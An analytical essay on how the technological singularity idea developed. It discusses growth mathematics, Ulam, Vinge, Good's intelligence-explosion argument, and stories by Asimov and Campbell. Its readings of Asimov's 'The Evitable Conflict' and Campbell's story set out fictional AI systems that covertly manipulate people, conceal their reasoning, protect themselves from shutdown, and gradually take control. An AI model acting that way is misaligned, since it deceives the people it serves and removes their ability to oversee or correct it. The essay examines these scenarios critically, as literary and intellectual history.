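# The technological singularity: how the hypothesis took shape in Asimov, Gibson and Kurzweil

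## What the singularity hypothesis claims and where the word came from

The technological singularity, or the Singularity, is a hypothesised point after which technological change escapes human control or understanding. Most proponents think the cause would be a machine more intelligent than the people who built it. The machine would take over invention, and events would then move too fast or too strangely for anyone to steer or foresee. Mathematicians and science-fiction writers developed the hypothesis in the second half of the twentieth century. It has since attracted philosophical work, growth models and many sceptics, and in 2026 several technology executives announced that the singularity had started.

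Popular accounts often trace the idea to three writers. Isaac Asimov (1920–1992), a Russian-born American biochemist, wrote the robot stories in which machines are built to follow the Three Laws of Robotics: do not harm humans, obey them, and preserve yourself, in that order of priority. William Gibson (born 1948), an American-Canadian novelist, made his name with *Neuromancer* (1984), which is about an artificial intelligence that outgrows its legal limits. Ray Kurzweil (born 1948), an American inventor of reading machines and speech software, argued in books published between 1999 and 2024 that computing power grows along a predictable curve, and he puts the Singularity at 2045. In what sense the idea originated with them depends on which idea one means, because the word "singularity" covers several.

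### Three claims under one name

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), founder of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, complained in a blog post that people were merging three separate theories into one. He gave each theory a moderate core claim and a strong claim. Sandberg's *An overview of models of technological singularity* (2009) traces the grouping to the philosopher Nick Bostrom in 1998, but Yudkowsky's post is useful because it sets out the premises of all three side by side.

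Accelerating change is the claim that technological progress keeps speeding up because technology supplies the tools for making more technology. Life changes faster now than it did 500 years ago, and it changed faster then than 5,000 years ago, so anyone who expects only as much change in the next fifty years as in the last fifty will underestimate it. The strong claim adds that the acceleration follows a smooth curve, usually an exponential, which forecasters can extend to predict dates. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, reports a typical calculation. Estimates of the brain's capacity are 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ operations a second, and computing power doubles every year and a half, so a single computer should match a brain within 20 to 30 years.

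The intelligence explosion rests on the premise that intelligence produces technology, so a technology that raises intelligence creates a feedback loop. It doesn't require progress to follow a smooth curve. I. J. Good, the British mathematician who coined the phrase in 1965, had in mind machines that design better machines. Yudkowsky's example is a person with a brain-computer interface, who would sensibly use the added intelligence to design a better interface. In the strong form of the claim, the process resembles a nuclear chain reaction, and each improvement must trigger, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size. If the average is 0.9, a single improvement leads to about nine more in all and the process dies out. If it is 1.1, the process keeps growing until it meets some physical limit, and by then, on Yudkowsky's account, it has produced superintelligence, an intellect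 far beyond the best human minds.

Another version of the hypothesis concerns the limit on prediction. Yudkowsky calls it the Event Horizon, after the boundary of a black hole, because light from inside that boundary never reaches an outside observer. Humans have been the cleverest beings on the planet for a hundred thousand years, and a future controlled by something cleverer would differ in kind from one with better gadgets. The strong claim is that nobody can predict such a future at all. Yudkowsky illustrates this with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. Anyone who could always predict Deep Blue's next move could play chess as well as Deep Blue. He names Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction novelist, as the advocate of this version.

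The core claims support one another, but the strong claims conflict. A forecaster might extend Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to make a prediction for 2099. This contradicts the claimed limit on prediction, since he is guessing what superhuman minds will do. It also contradicts the intelligence explosion, since research at machine speed would outpace the old curve. So evidence for one strong claim can count against another, and refuting one does not refute the other two.

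Sandberg counts nine meanings of the word. One is the inflexion point, when growth stops speeding up and begins to slow, which is nearly the opposite of runaway growth. Yudkowsky dismisses this meaning as a definition with no argument attached. Another meaning is progress that becomes infinite within a finite time. This comes closest to what the word means in mathematics, though Sandberg believes few people, if any, find it plausible.

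### The mathematical meaning

The function 1/(T − t), where t is the present date and T a fixed future date, both in years, grows without limit as t approaches T. Ten years before T, it equals 0.1; one year before, 1; five weeks before, about 10; and less than nine hours before, 1,000. At T the formula divides by zero, so the function has no value. Mathematicians call such a point a singularity. On a graph, the curve climbs ever more steeply toward a vertical line at T, called an asymptote, but never touches it.

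An exponential curve has no such point. A quantity that doubles every year reaches 1,024 times its starting value after ten years and roughly 10³⁰ times after a hundred, but its value is finite on every date. The curve also has no real bend where it "takes off". Any ten years of it are a scaled copy of any other ten, and rescaling the vertical axis moves the apparent bend. A forecaster who wants to place the Singularity on an exponential therefore has to bring in a threshold from outside, such as the computing power of a brain.

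The two curves differ in their doubling time, which stays fixed for the exponential and shrinks for 1/(T − t). Hutter quotes a 1996 argument by Yudkowsky that turns the first into the second. Suppose computing speed doubles with every two years of research, and AI systems running on those computers take over the research. The first doubling takes two years. The researchers then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the next six months, and the next three. Infinitely many doublings fit into four years, because 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to 4. Hutter points out that, if the argument holds, Moore's law implies its own breakdown through acceleration, rather than through the slowdown people usually expect.

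Economists express the same contrast with a growth law, dA/dt = kAʳ, where A is the level of capability, k is a constant, and r measures how strongly the present level feeds back into growth. Growth is exponential when r = 1, but for any r above 1 the curve has a vertical asymptote at a finite date, and r = 2 with k = 1 gives exactly 1/(T − t). Growth can also be faster than exponential without such an asymptote. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) gives the example of growth proportional to A log A, which produces a double exponential, a curve whose exponent itself grows exponentially. This curve overtakes every ordinary exponential but is still finite on every date.

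The same paper draws attention to the generation time, the time one trip round the feedback loop takes. If every redesign of an AI system takes at least a month, at most twelve fit in a year, and twelve finite improvements cannot add up to an infinite one, however large each is. An intelligence explosion has a singularity in the strict sense only if the generation time shrinks towards zero.

World population is a real example of growth departing from such a curve. Sandberg reproduces a 1993 model by the economist Michael Kremer in which more people have more ideas and better technology feeds more people, so population grows at a rate proportional to its square. This is the r = 2 case, a hyperbola, and the hyperbola associated with the historical figures reaches infinity in 2026. When *Singularity as phase transition* appeared in 2011, United Nations projections already showed the trend breaking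 down, mostly because of falling fertility. The world population in 2026 was a little over eight billion.

Almost nobody expects a real quantity to become infinite. Hutter thinks the laws of physics will probably forbid it, and *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* treats the asymptote as a warning that some factor missing from the model must take over before growth becomes infinite. Sandberg regrets the word "singularity" because people hear the mathematical term and dismiss the whole subject as unphysical. They dismiss it too quickly, since a hyperbola can fit a process well over an enormous rise and fail only near the top, and the limit on prediction does not depend on any growth curve.

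### Ulam's report of von Neumann

The word "singularity" entered the discussion of technology through an obituary. John von Neumann, the Hungarian-American mathematician who did founding work in game theory and computing, died on 8 February 1957. His friend Stanislaw Ulam (1958) wrote a tribute, *John von Neumann*, for the Bulletin of the American Mathematical Society. On its fifth page, Ulam quotes von Neumann on the possibility that humanity might lose its curiosity about science. In the next sentence, which is not in quotation marks, Ulam recalls one conversation about the "ever accelerating progress of technology" and changes in how people live, which together seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race". Human affairs could not go on in their familiar form after that point, he writes.

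Ulam does not date the conversation, name who else took part, or say which speaker used the word, so it may be von Neumann's or come from Ulam's own summary. The sentence concerns technology and ways of living in general. It does not mention thinking machines or minds greater than human, although von Neumann spent his last years on a theory of automata that Ulam describes three pages later. In the terms above, it belongs to accelerating change, with a hint that the familiar rules will eventually stop applying.

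Letters between Oppenheimer and Ulam (1958) shows that the sentence was already in the draft Ulam sent on 30 December 1957 to J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who directed the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, where von Neumann had been a professor. Ulam apologised for his haste and asked what he should omit or add. Oppenheimer, who knew von Neumann well, replied on 9 January that he would not change a word, though this does not confirm that the conversation went as Ulam remembered it.

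Some later writers have turned Ulam's recollection into a firmer claim by von Neumann. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, presented the sentence as Ulam's paraphrase and observed that von Neumann seemed to be thinking of "normal progress", not the superhuman intellect that Vinge considers the essence of the singularity. Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, treats the remark as a forecast by von Neumann. EBSCO's reference entry *Technological singularity* dates his use of the term to 1958, a year after his death. Ulam thought von Neumann had been right about much of the approach to the Second World War but wrong about the new calamity he expected straight after it.

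Eden also holds that the metaphor comes from black holes and not from mathematics. This is fair for Vinge's later usage but looks doubtful for Ulam's sentence. "Essential singularity" is a standard term in complex analysis, the study of functions of complex numbers. It denotes a point near which a function comes as close as one likes to every possible value. (The function 1/(T − t) has a milder kind of singularity, a pole, where it goes to infinity.) A page later, Ulam borrows another term from complex analysis when he describes von Neumann extending history into the future by "a sort of analytic continuation". Both men were mathematicians, so the phrase more likely came from their own field, though Ulam does not say how literally either of them meant it.

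### The order of events

The word acquired its present sense twenty-five years later. The earliest quotation in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's entry *Singularity* comes from a column by Vinge in the January 1983 issue of the magazine Omni. The column predicts that humans will soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that history will then reach a transition "as impenetrable as the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". In his list of writings, *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, Vinge calls the column his "first in-print fling at the Singularity". Yudkowsky credits Vinge with coining the word. This is correct for the present sense, but Vinge was not the first to apply the word to technological progress.

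*The Advent of Technological Singularity* (Lara, Lizcano and colleagues, 2019) traces the idea back to long before the word. It names the French philosopher Condorcet, writing in 1795, as the first to describe a singularity in human intellectual powers.

| Year | Author and work | Bearing on the hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| 1950 | Asimov, "The Evitable Conflict", the last story of *I, Robot* | Machines govern the world economy and humans cannot check their reasoning |
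| 1956 | Asimov, "The Last Question" | Computers design their own successors |
| 1958 | Ulam, obituary of von Neumann | The word "singularity", for progress in general |
| 1965 | Good, "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine" | The intelligence explosion |
| 1983 | Vinge, column in Omni | The word attached to superhuman intelligence |
| 1984 | Gibson, *Neuromancer* | An artificial intelligence escapes its legal limits |
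| 1993 | Vinge, *The Coming Technological Singularity* | The limit on prediction, argued at length |
| 1999–2024 | Kurzweil, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) and *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024) | Accelerating change, with dates |

Neither Gibson nor Kurzweil can be the source of the word, because Vinge used it in print a year before *Neuromancer* and sixteen years before the earliest Kurzweil book listed here. The dates are less conclusive about who first described the mechanism. Asimov was writing about computers that design better computers nine years before Good named the process, so he is the only one of the three who may have described it first.

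## Asimov's machines that build their successors and govern beyond human checking

Asimov began with harmless robots. In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, which opened in 1921 and introduced the word "robot", artificial men overthrow humanity, and in Edmond Hamilton's story "The Metal Giants" (1926), machines smash buildings. RealClearBooks' *What Isaac Asimov Reveals About Living with AI* (2025) contrasts both with Asimov's early story "Robbie", in which a robot keeps a small girl company, never threatens anyone, and goes back to the factory because her mother distrusts machines.

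This docility comes from the Three Laws of Robotics, which Asimov formulated in the early 1940s. The First Law, which Big Think prints in full, forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. Other writers adopted the Laws widely, which a critic quoted in *Fictional Computers and Their Themes* believes strengthened the idea of the robot as a servant that doesn't rebel. Roger Clarke observes that the Laws appear to guarantee human dominion over robots, though difficulties arise in the stories. In "The Evitable Conflict", humans lose control of their future because the machines obey the Laws.

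### A design in ten steps

"The Evitable Conflict", the last story in Asimov's *I, Robot* (1950), is set in 2052. It first appeared in the magazine Astounding in June 1950 (Telltale Books, *The Evitable Conflict*). Four calculating Machines run the world economy, one for each great region. They have ended unemployment, shortages and famine, and Stephen Byerley, the World Co-ordinator, believes they have ended war as well. Nobody argues about who should own the factories anymore, because any sensible owner follows the Machine's advice.

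Byerley is uneasy about some small faults. World Steel has overproduced by 20,000 long tons. A canal in Mexico is two months late, the mercury mines at Almadén in Spain have fallen short since the spring, and a food plant at Tientsin in China is laying off workers. None of this matters much, but the Machines shouldn't make mistakes at all. Byerley asks Vincent Silver, the director of research at the company that built them, to have them checked, but Silver replies that no human could do it.

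His reason is how the company designed them. A team of mathematicians spent several years calculating a positronic brain (Asimov's imaginary robot brain) that could do similar calculations. With its help they calculated a more complicated brain, used that one to calculate an even more complicated one, and arrived at the Machines after ten such steps. Asimov gives no figures for the growth in complexity, but if each step only tripled it, ten steps would multiply it by about 59,000. Anyone who wanted to verify the last design would have to trust the calculations of the brain before it, and so on back to the first brain, which humans calculated unaided.

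Silver offers only an assurance, not a check. He says the Machines correct themselves, so an error in their circuits would violate the laws of nature. That covers faults in the mechanism but not whether the answers are good. Byerley cannot check the answers either, because a Machine sifts a nearly endless mass of data almost instantly, and even a person who understood every circuit could not repeat its reasoning. He has his staff give the Machine the original data on steel, its own answer and the overproduction that followed, and ask it to account for the difference. It replies, "The matter admits of no explanation."

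The design process resembles the one in Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), where a machine better than any human at designing machines goes on to design better ones. Asimov published his version fifteen years earlier, but it lacks several parts of an intelligence explosion. Mathematicians direct the process throughout, and it stops at ten steps. Silver gives a duration only for the first step, so nothing suggests that the later ones went faster. The Machines are also specialists. Byerley denies that they are the "super-brains" of the Sunday papers, and one of his regional deputies points out that a Machine cannot replace the buyers who grade cotton by feel, because the buyers can't explain what they are feeling for. An ultraintelligent machine would not have this limitation, because Good defines it as one that surpasses every human in every intellectual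 activity.

### What the small errors turn out to be

Silver has ruled out bad circuits, so Byerley considers false data. Hiram Mackenzie, who administers the Northern Region, tells him that a Machine rejects any figure that conflicts with the rest of its information. If someone entered an average July temperature in Iowa of 57 degrees Fahrenheit, it would not give an answer. To get false data past it, a saboteur would need a set of figures that were all subtly wrong but consistent with one another, and Mackenzie thinks no human could produce one.

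The remaining explanation is that people disobeyed the Machines, and Byerley finds what seems to be proof. The people involved in the failures belong to the Society for Humanity, a small association of powerful men who resent being told what to do by a Machine. Its members include five directors of World Steel; Francisco Villafranca, the engineer in charge of the canal; at least one of the men involved at Almadén; and Rama Vrasayana, whose iodine plant in the East has gone into receivership. Byerley concludes that they are trying to discredit the Machines by ignoring correct instructions, and he plans to outlaw the Society and bar its members from responsible posts.

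He puts the plan to Susan Calvin, who has spent her life studying robot behaviour at the company. (Her profession is "robopsychology", a word of Asimov's that the AI researcher Marvin Minsky, in notes on his novel *Turing Option*, wanted as the title of a book.) Calvin tells Byerley that his plan will fail. She accepts that the circuits are sound and the data true, but draws a different conclusion:

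1. When an executive departs from a Machine's instructions, the departure becomes part of the data for the next problem. The Machine can measure his tendency to disobey and bias its next answer, so that his disobedience brings him to the result it wanted.
2. Nobody can therefore disobey a Machine to any effect, and if the Society's members are losing money and positions, the Machines intend it.
3. The Machines work for all humanity and not for single people, so for them the First Law widens: a Machine must not harm humanity, or let harm come to it by failing to act.
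4. Economic disruption harms humanity more than anything else, and its likeliest future cause is the destruction of the Machines.
5. The Machines must therefore protect themselves for humanity's sake, and they do it by easing their enemies out of influence with as little harm as possible.
6. An explanation would make people unhappy and hurt their pride, which is also harm, so the Machines give none.

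On this reading, the apparent errors are deliberate. Vrasayana now works as an engineer in the plant that put his own out of business, with lower pay and no power to do damage. Calvin then extends the conclusion well beyond the Society. She argues that if the Machines must prevent harm to humanity, they must guide it towards whatever way of life is best for it, which could be farming, complete urbanisation, a caste system or anarchy. Only the Machines know which, and they will lead humanity there without announcing it, since people would resist.

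### Is Calvin right about what the Machines are doing?

Calvin admits that she is guessing, but two details in the story favour her theory over Byerley's. Villafranca insisted that he had followed the Machine faithfully and that its answer had been different the first time. Vrasayana's trouble began when the Machine allowed a more efficient plant to open in his city without warning him to modernise. Byerley's theory requires disobedience in every case, but nobody says that Vrasayana disobeyed, and it was the Machine that behaved oddly.

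Her theory is hard to test, as any theory about a perfect conspirator is. A Machine that was hiding its plans would refuse to explain itself, but so might one that had failed, since Silver thinks the First Law would stop it from admitting that its own answer could harm anyone. The Society's fate wouldn't settle the question either, because the theory can explain its collapse as the Machines' work and its survival as a sign that they judged it harmless.

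The argument depends most on the claim about disobedience, which looks shaky. To cancel out an executive's defiance, a Machine must predict people accurately, and in the story one failed to. Lincoln Ngoma, who runs the Tropic Region, remembers a labour shortage in Mexico that arose because there were too few women nearby, and nobody had thought to give the Machine any data about sex. The Machines also have no data on how expert buyers judge cotton, so they may also lack data on how a proud man reacts to an order. Calvin could answer that the Machines learn from every refusal, but that would only make them good at predicting people who refuse often.

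### What happens to the First Law

Nobody at the company rewrites the First Law, but Calvin infers an extended version from the Machines' job. Besides protecting more people, the extension lets a Machine injure Vrasayana slightly for everyone else's benefit, which the original law forbids. Calvin says a Machine can do a human being no more than minimal harm, and only to save a greater number.

The order of priority also changes. Self-preservation comes last in the Three Laws, but once humanity depends on the Machines, their survival helps protect humanity and so falls under the First Law. Calvin calls it their "first care". Obedience becomes a lower priority, and she predicts that the elected head of the world government will keep running into trouble if he tries to ban the Society.

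A rule that weighs one harm against another needs a measure of harm, and the Law doesn't contain one. Calvin uses "economic dislocations" as the measure, and Byerley agrees without argument. A minute later she allows that humanity might be better off in a farming civilisation with fewer people. The Machines could hardly bring that about without massive economic dislocation, though they might do it so slowly that nobody suffered. Her two statements rest on different ideas of what is good for people, and her proof that the Machines must protect themselves depends on the first. A Machine could not choose between these ideas just by knowing more facts than humans do.

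The word "human" can be stretched in the same way. In "That Thou Art Mindful of Him", a later story that Asimov reprinted in *The Complete Robot*, robots that design other robots begin to ask which beings ought to count as human. A robot that defined the word narrowly enough could hurt many people without breaking a Law. Vinge raised a different objection in 1993, arguing that rules strict enough to work would leave a machine weaker than its unrestricted competitors.

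### Does control pass to the Machines?

On paper, humans still govern, since they hold all the offices and a Machine has no police to enforce its advice. Ngoma calls his Machine "just a convenience, just a laborsaving device" and is sure his region could manage without it. Ching Hso-lin, who is responsible for half the people on Earth, describes his post as largely a sinecure because the Machine does all the work.

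Whether Ngoma is right depends on what would happen if people tried to manage without the Machines, and if Calvin is right they would never get that far. People could still choose what to eat, where to live and whom to elect, but they could not get rid of the Machines, because anyone who might organise the attempt would lose his position first. Control would have passed to the Machines even if they never used it for anything else, and it would have passed gradually, without a revolt or an identifiable date. Deseret News (2026) compares the story with the present economy and finds the same gradual change in software that manages supply chains, screens job applicants and sets grocery prices, with people giving up a little control for convenience at each step. The comparison is fair as far as dependence goes, though none of the software the article lists defends itself against being switched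 off.

Calvin tells Byerley that humanity has lost nothing, because it never had a say in its future. It was always at the mercy of climate, war and economic forces that it did not understand. She says the Machines now understand those forces and treat people kindly.

This argument has some merit. A peasant in a famine has less control over his life than Vrasayana has in his new job, and anyone who refuses the Machines on behalf of human dignity is asking other people to go hungry for it. But people gained control over climate and disease by learning how they worked. Unlike the weather, the Machines study people and counter what they do. They also keep their reasons secret, so nobody can learn from them how the economy works or find out whether they have made a mistake.

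The secrecy also weakens Calvin's case. She thinks the truth would hurt human pride, so she must think people care about directing their own affairs. If they care enough that the loss of control has to be hidden from them, the loss itself ought to count as a harm. Big Think makes a related point about robots in general, that people mind being powerless more than they mind coming second.

All this assumes that the Machines are benevolent. Byerley asks how anyone can take a chance on that, and Calvin answers, "You must." Her confidence rests on the First Law, which reached the Machines through ten designs that no human could check. Silver vouches for the circuits, but nobody in the story explains how the company knows that the Law came through unaltered. Calvin has just shown that the Law changed, so that it now protects humanity instead of individual people.

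Asimov gives readers reason to think Calvin is biased. In the preceding story, "Evidence", she says she likes robots considerably better than people and argues that a robot would make the best possible ruler because it would be incapable of harm, tyranny or corruption. She adds that it would leave after a decent term, because people would be hurt to learn that a robot had governed them. She suspects that Byerley is such a robot, but nobody can ever prove it because he later has his body atomised. The Machines serve no such term, and Calvin ends by claiming that only they are inevitable from now on.

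"The Evitable Conflict" fits the broad definition of the Singularity, a point after which change escapes human control or understanding, better than one might expect from its modest machines. It also anticipates part of the idea that people cannot predict what follows the Singularity, since Calvin cannot say whether the Machines will lead humanity to a farming future or an urban one. The change is slow, however, because the Machines adjust the economy by fractions of a percent, and people notice only if they look at the accounts.

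### From Multivac to the final AC

"The Last Question" has the missing step, a computer that designs its successor without human help. Telltale Books' *The Last Question* dates the story's first publication to November 1956, in Science Fiction Quarterly. Asimov's story follows one line of computers over ten trillion years. In each of six eras, someone asks in one form or another whether entropy, the running-down of the universe, can be reversed, and the computer replies that it has insufficient data for a meaningful answer.

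| Computer | When | Maintenance and design | Human life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multivac | 2061 | Adjusts and corrects itself; attendants feed it data and translate its answers | Two drunken technicians bet five dollars |
| Microvac, a ship's computer | More than a thousand years later | Designer not named | A family with two girls moves to a new planet |
| Galactic AC | About 20,000 years after humans first harnessed stars | Designer not named | Immortal people worry about overcrowding |
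| Universal AC | Undated; each model lasts a million years or more | Each model designs and builds the next | Minds roam space while their bodies lie dormant |
| Cosmic AC | After a hundred billion years of collecting data | Exists entirely outside ordinary space | All human minds act as one |
| AC | Ten trillion years after Multivac | Exists only in hyperspace | The last human mind fuses with it |

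Multivac is already beyond human checking. No one understands its circuits as a whole any longer, and it has to correct itself because no human could do so quickly or well enough. These corrections are maintenance rather than self-improvement, however, and attendants still put questions into a form it can use.

The change comes with the Universal AC. Zee Prime, a human mind drifting between galaxies, knows that humans have long had no part in making one. Each model spends its existence gathering the data it needs to build a more capable successor, which then absorbs its data and individuality. This merging explains why the later machines should care about what the earlier ones cared about, a question "The Evitable Conflict" leaves open.

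This is recursive self-improvement, because AI systems improve AI systems, and each improvement helps to make the next. An intelligence explosion also requires the rounds of improvement to get shorter. In the argument that Hutter quotes, researchers who think twice as fast finish the next round in half the time. Each Universal AC takes a million years or more over its round, and Asimov gives no sign that the rounds get shorter. At most ten million of them would fit into the whole ten trillion years.

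The delay arises because Asimov's computers lack data, not thinking power. The Cosmic AC has been collecting data for a hundred billion years and still can't answer, and AC solves the problem only after it has gathered every fact in the universe and related them all to one another. A machine that thinks twice as fast must still wait just as long to observe a star burn out. If progress depends on observing slow processes, greater intelligence shortens the cycle much less than is assumed in the explosion argument. Asimov doesn't present this as an objection, but it is a serious one for science, except for work that a computer can do by calculation alone, such as much of the design of other computers.

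The story does describe accelerating change, but in population. In the third era an official named MQ-17J recalls that humans took a million years to fill one small world and only fifteen thousand more to fill the Galaxy. Now their numbers double every ten years. He predicts that they will fill a thousand galaxies in a hundred years, a million in a thousand years, and the entire known universe in ten thousand. The first figure is right, since ten doublings multiply a number by 1,024, but the others are far too slow. Twenty doublings pass a million, so humans would fill the millionth galaxy in 200 years, and the hundred billion galaxies that his colleague has just mentioned in about 365. MQ-17J, whose role is to warn about exponential growth, falls back on linear thinking himself. The growth doesn't last, and by Zee Prime's time few new people are coming into existence.

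### What happens to the humans

Human minds merge with the computer only at the very end. Before that, they learn to leave their bodies, then flow into one another until humanity thinks as a single being called Man. As the last stars go out, these minds fuse with AC one at a time, each losing its identity in what Asimov describes as "somehow not a loss but a gain". He doesn't explain what the gain is or who is left to enjoy it. AC is soon working alone, and when it finds out how to reverse entropy, there is no one left to tell. It carries out the reversal instead, with the words "LET THERE BE LIGHT!"

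For most of the story, though, human life remains easy to describe. Machines far more capable than any person exist throughout, yet a reader in 1956 could have followed every conversation. More than a thousand years after Multivac, parents still hush their children, and a father expects his great-grandchildren to look for new worlds because this one will be overcrowded. The immortal officials of the Galactic era worry about how the council will receive a pessimistic report. Zee Prime is barely human in form, but he is disappointed to find that the original Galaxy of Man looks like all the others.

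This fits badly with the claim that nobody can foresee life once minds greater than human shape it. A defender of that claim might say that Asimov failed to imagine the consequences of his own machines and gave the far future the manners of the 1950s. I think that is partly true of the family on the spaceship, but another reason is that the story's computers wait for people to ask them things. They solve ageing and interstellar travel and then go on answering questions, so events continue to follow human wishes for billions of years. Only the Cosmic AC is beyond description, because its size and nature no longer have meaning in any terms that Man can comprehend, and only AC's last act is something that no human could have expected.

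### Campbell's earlier and faster version

John W. Campbell wrote about machines that make better machines before Asimov did. His story *The Last Evolution* (Campbell, 1932) appeared in Amazing Stories eighteen years before "The Evitable Conflict". Campbell took control of Astounding in 1937, and the magazine later published Asimov's story.

Campbell's story opens in the year 2538. Machines think and work independently, and the human population has shrunk from nearly ten billion to two million, most of whom play games. Invaders arrive from another star with a beam that kills every living thing but leaves machines unharmed. To find a defence, the science-machines pool their memories in a new brain, F-1, which holds six centuries of human research and another century of joint research by humans and machines. They finish it in a day. Almost at once, F-1 builds F-2, a smaller machine that runs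 on the annihilation of matter, and burns out its own generators in the process. F-2 could repair F-1 but decides it is "not worth it, my type is better", and takes F-1 apart.

F-2 then builds a being of pure force, a sphere that tells F-2 that things made of matter are inefficient and that it can exist alone, then fires on its maker. F-2 destroys it with a power plant it had prepared beforehand and builds a second sphere, which is friendly. This one turns an enemy warship inside out without damaging it, and the invaders go home. Only two humans are still alive by then. Long afterwards, F-2 reports that countless millions of the force-beings inhabit the solar system.

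Campbell comes much closer than Asimov to an intelligence explosion. His machines pass through several generations in days. Roal, one of the last two humans, explains that life needs thousands of years to advance a step, whereas a machine can leap ahead overnight. The resulting intelligence says that the invaders cannot comprehend it. Campbell also saw that a machine could build something cleverer than itself that had no reason to be loyal, a danger neither of Asimov's stories takes up.

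The story still differs from what Good later argued. The machines need more than intelligence for the decisive steps. F-1 begins from Roal's half-dreamed idea about hydrogen, which it says logic could not have reached by working forwards, and F-2 sets out to build the force-being after Roal has described one. The sequence also ends, as the title indicates. F-2 calls the force-beings eternal and omniscient, and a being that already knows everything has nothing left to improve. The machines fight to save humanity, but the invaders kill it. Roal nevertheless decides that his species was a parasite and that its disappearance is for the best, which is further than Calvin ever goes, despite her preference for robots.

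### Asimov's essays on computers and the brain

A story isn't necessarily a forecast, so Asimov's non-fiction is the better guide to what he believed. Hayadan's *The computer and the brain according to Asimov* reproduces two of his essays in Hebrew translation, and his views differ between them.

The earlier essay, "Our Intelligent Servants" in the translated title, argues that computers will match human intelligence and pass it. Asimov first notes that a nerve carries signals at about 100 metres a second, so a signal would need two and a half minutes to cross a brain 15 kilometres wide. Electrical signals travel at up to 300,000 kilometres a second, so one could cross a computer 600 kilometres wide in a five-hundredth of a second, about as long as a signal takes to cross a human brain. He concludes that a computer the size of a large asteroid could still process information as fast as a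 person, and says he has heard of no theoretical upper limit on machine intelligence.

The arithmetic is correct, but the comparison with a brain favors the asteroid. A component that switches a billion times a second would wait two million cycles for a signal from the far side. Distance would therefore slow a giant computer more than a small one, even if the giant one were still no slower than a brain.

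He then answers two objections. To people who doubt that a computer could write a symphony, he asks whether they could. He argues that the few who can have only a particular arrangement of atoms and molecules in their heads, and that a builder could arrange atoms in a computer too. To people who say that computers do only what they are programmed to do, he replies that brains also do only what their genes have programmed them to do, which includes learning. Both replies are good arguments that machine intelligence is possible, but they give little indication of when anyone will achieve it.

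If computers do overtake people, Asimov thinks they may be the next step in evolution and may have to take humanity's place. Being kind as well as intelligent, they might let humans die out gradually and keep a few as pets. Given what people are doing to one another and to the rest of life on Earth, he suggests that the real danger is that the replacements will arrive too late. This view is closer to Roal's verdict than to anything in "The Last Question". In the essay, computers become superior because their parts get smaller and the whole gets bigger. Asimov does not argue that computers would design the next ones, so this succession has no feedback loop.

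The later essay, "Reflections on Personal Computers", treats the computer as a tool like the multiplication table. The answer to 9 × 7 is already contained in the question, and a person with enough pebbles and patience would also get 63, only more slowly than a computer. Asimov could write well without knowing how he did it, so he could not program a machine to do it. He allows that computers may one day show every human skill, but not in the foreseeable future, and he would rather see two different kinds of intelligence work together.

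Hayadan thinks the personal computer changed Asimov's mind. It looks to me more like a change of emphasis, since Asimov still grants that full equality is conceivable, but his forecast certainly changed. The new argument is weaker than the old one. An answer contained in the data is little help if no human could extract it in a lifetime, and the people in "The Evitable Conflict" are in exactly that position. The point about writing repeats the one about the cotton buyers, that experts can't state their rules, so nobody can enter them into a machine. This holds only as long as someone has to write the rules down, and Asimov himself had given a way around that in the earlier essay, when he expected future computers to learn.

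## Good's argument that machines designing machines would cause an intelligence explosion

The statistician I. J. Good based his case for an intelligence explosion on machines that learn, which don't need a programmer to write down every rule. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) proposed training such a machine much as parents train a baby, by demonstration, with rewards and penalties, and later by talking to it.

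Good thought the hard part would be building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Spending many times more money would then produce a machine with the potential of a human baby, and spending slightly more would produce one with the potential of a baby Newton. People would educate this machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. Science would then develop explosively, far faster than any science ever had. He guessed that this would happen in 1978.

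### The argument of 1965

Three years later Good compressed the end of this story into three sentences. They come from *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, a paper of more than fifty pages that is mostly about memory and meaning in the brain, because Good believed that designing such a machine would require a better understanding of human thought. The argument runs as follows:

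1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever.
2. The design of machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines.
4. An intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention that humans need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

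The definition is so demanding that the third step follows easily, since a machine that beats people at everything also beats them at design. The argument does not need a definition this demanding, however. Chalmers (2010) points out in *The Singularity* that a system well below human level overall could start the process if it could design a system better than itself.

Good also compares the machine with individual people, whereas people design computers in organisations of thousands. A machine somewhat better than the best engineer would not necessarily out-design the engineer's whole company. Good partly answers this objection in his earlier essay, where he argues that machines could exchange information much faster than committee members can talk, so several could work as one.

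"Better" in the third step could mean better than the machines humans design or better than the machine doing the designing. Chalmers argues that the first meaning leads to the second. If humans built the first ultraintelligent machine, it is no better than the best machine humans can design. It is a better designer than humans are, so it can design a machine better than that one, and therefore better than itself. The same reasoning applies to its successor, which is a better designer still.

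Quotations often omit Good's proviso that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to control it. Chalmers leaves it out, as does organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's*, but Vinge included it in 1993. The condition is odd because the machine's advice would be worthless unless it were already docile, in which case people would need the advice less. They could still use it to control the machine's successors, and would do well to ask for it before those successors existed.

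In 1962 Good had considered the possibility that a selfish machine might refuse to design a much better one to replace it. He suggested letting it improve itself instead, for example by growing larger. This would remove its reason to refuse, but also the chance for people to inspect a separate new machine before switching it on. Good wanted only one such machine to exist in the end, under the control of the United Nations, because several might come into conflict.

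### The forecast and its failure

Good wrote in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not appear within the twentieth century, but none did. Deep Blue, the century's most famous AI system, could only play chess.

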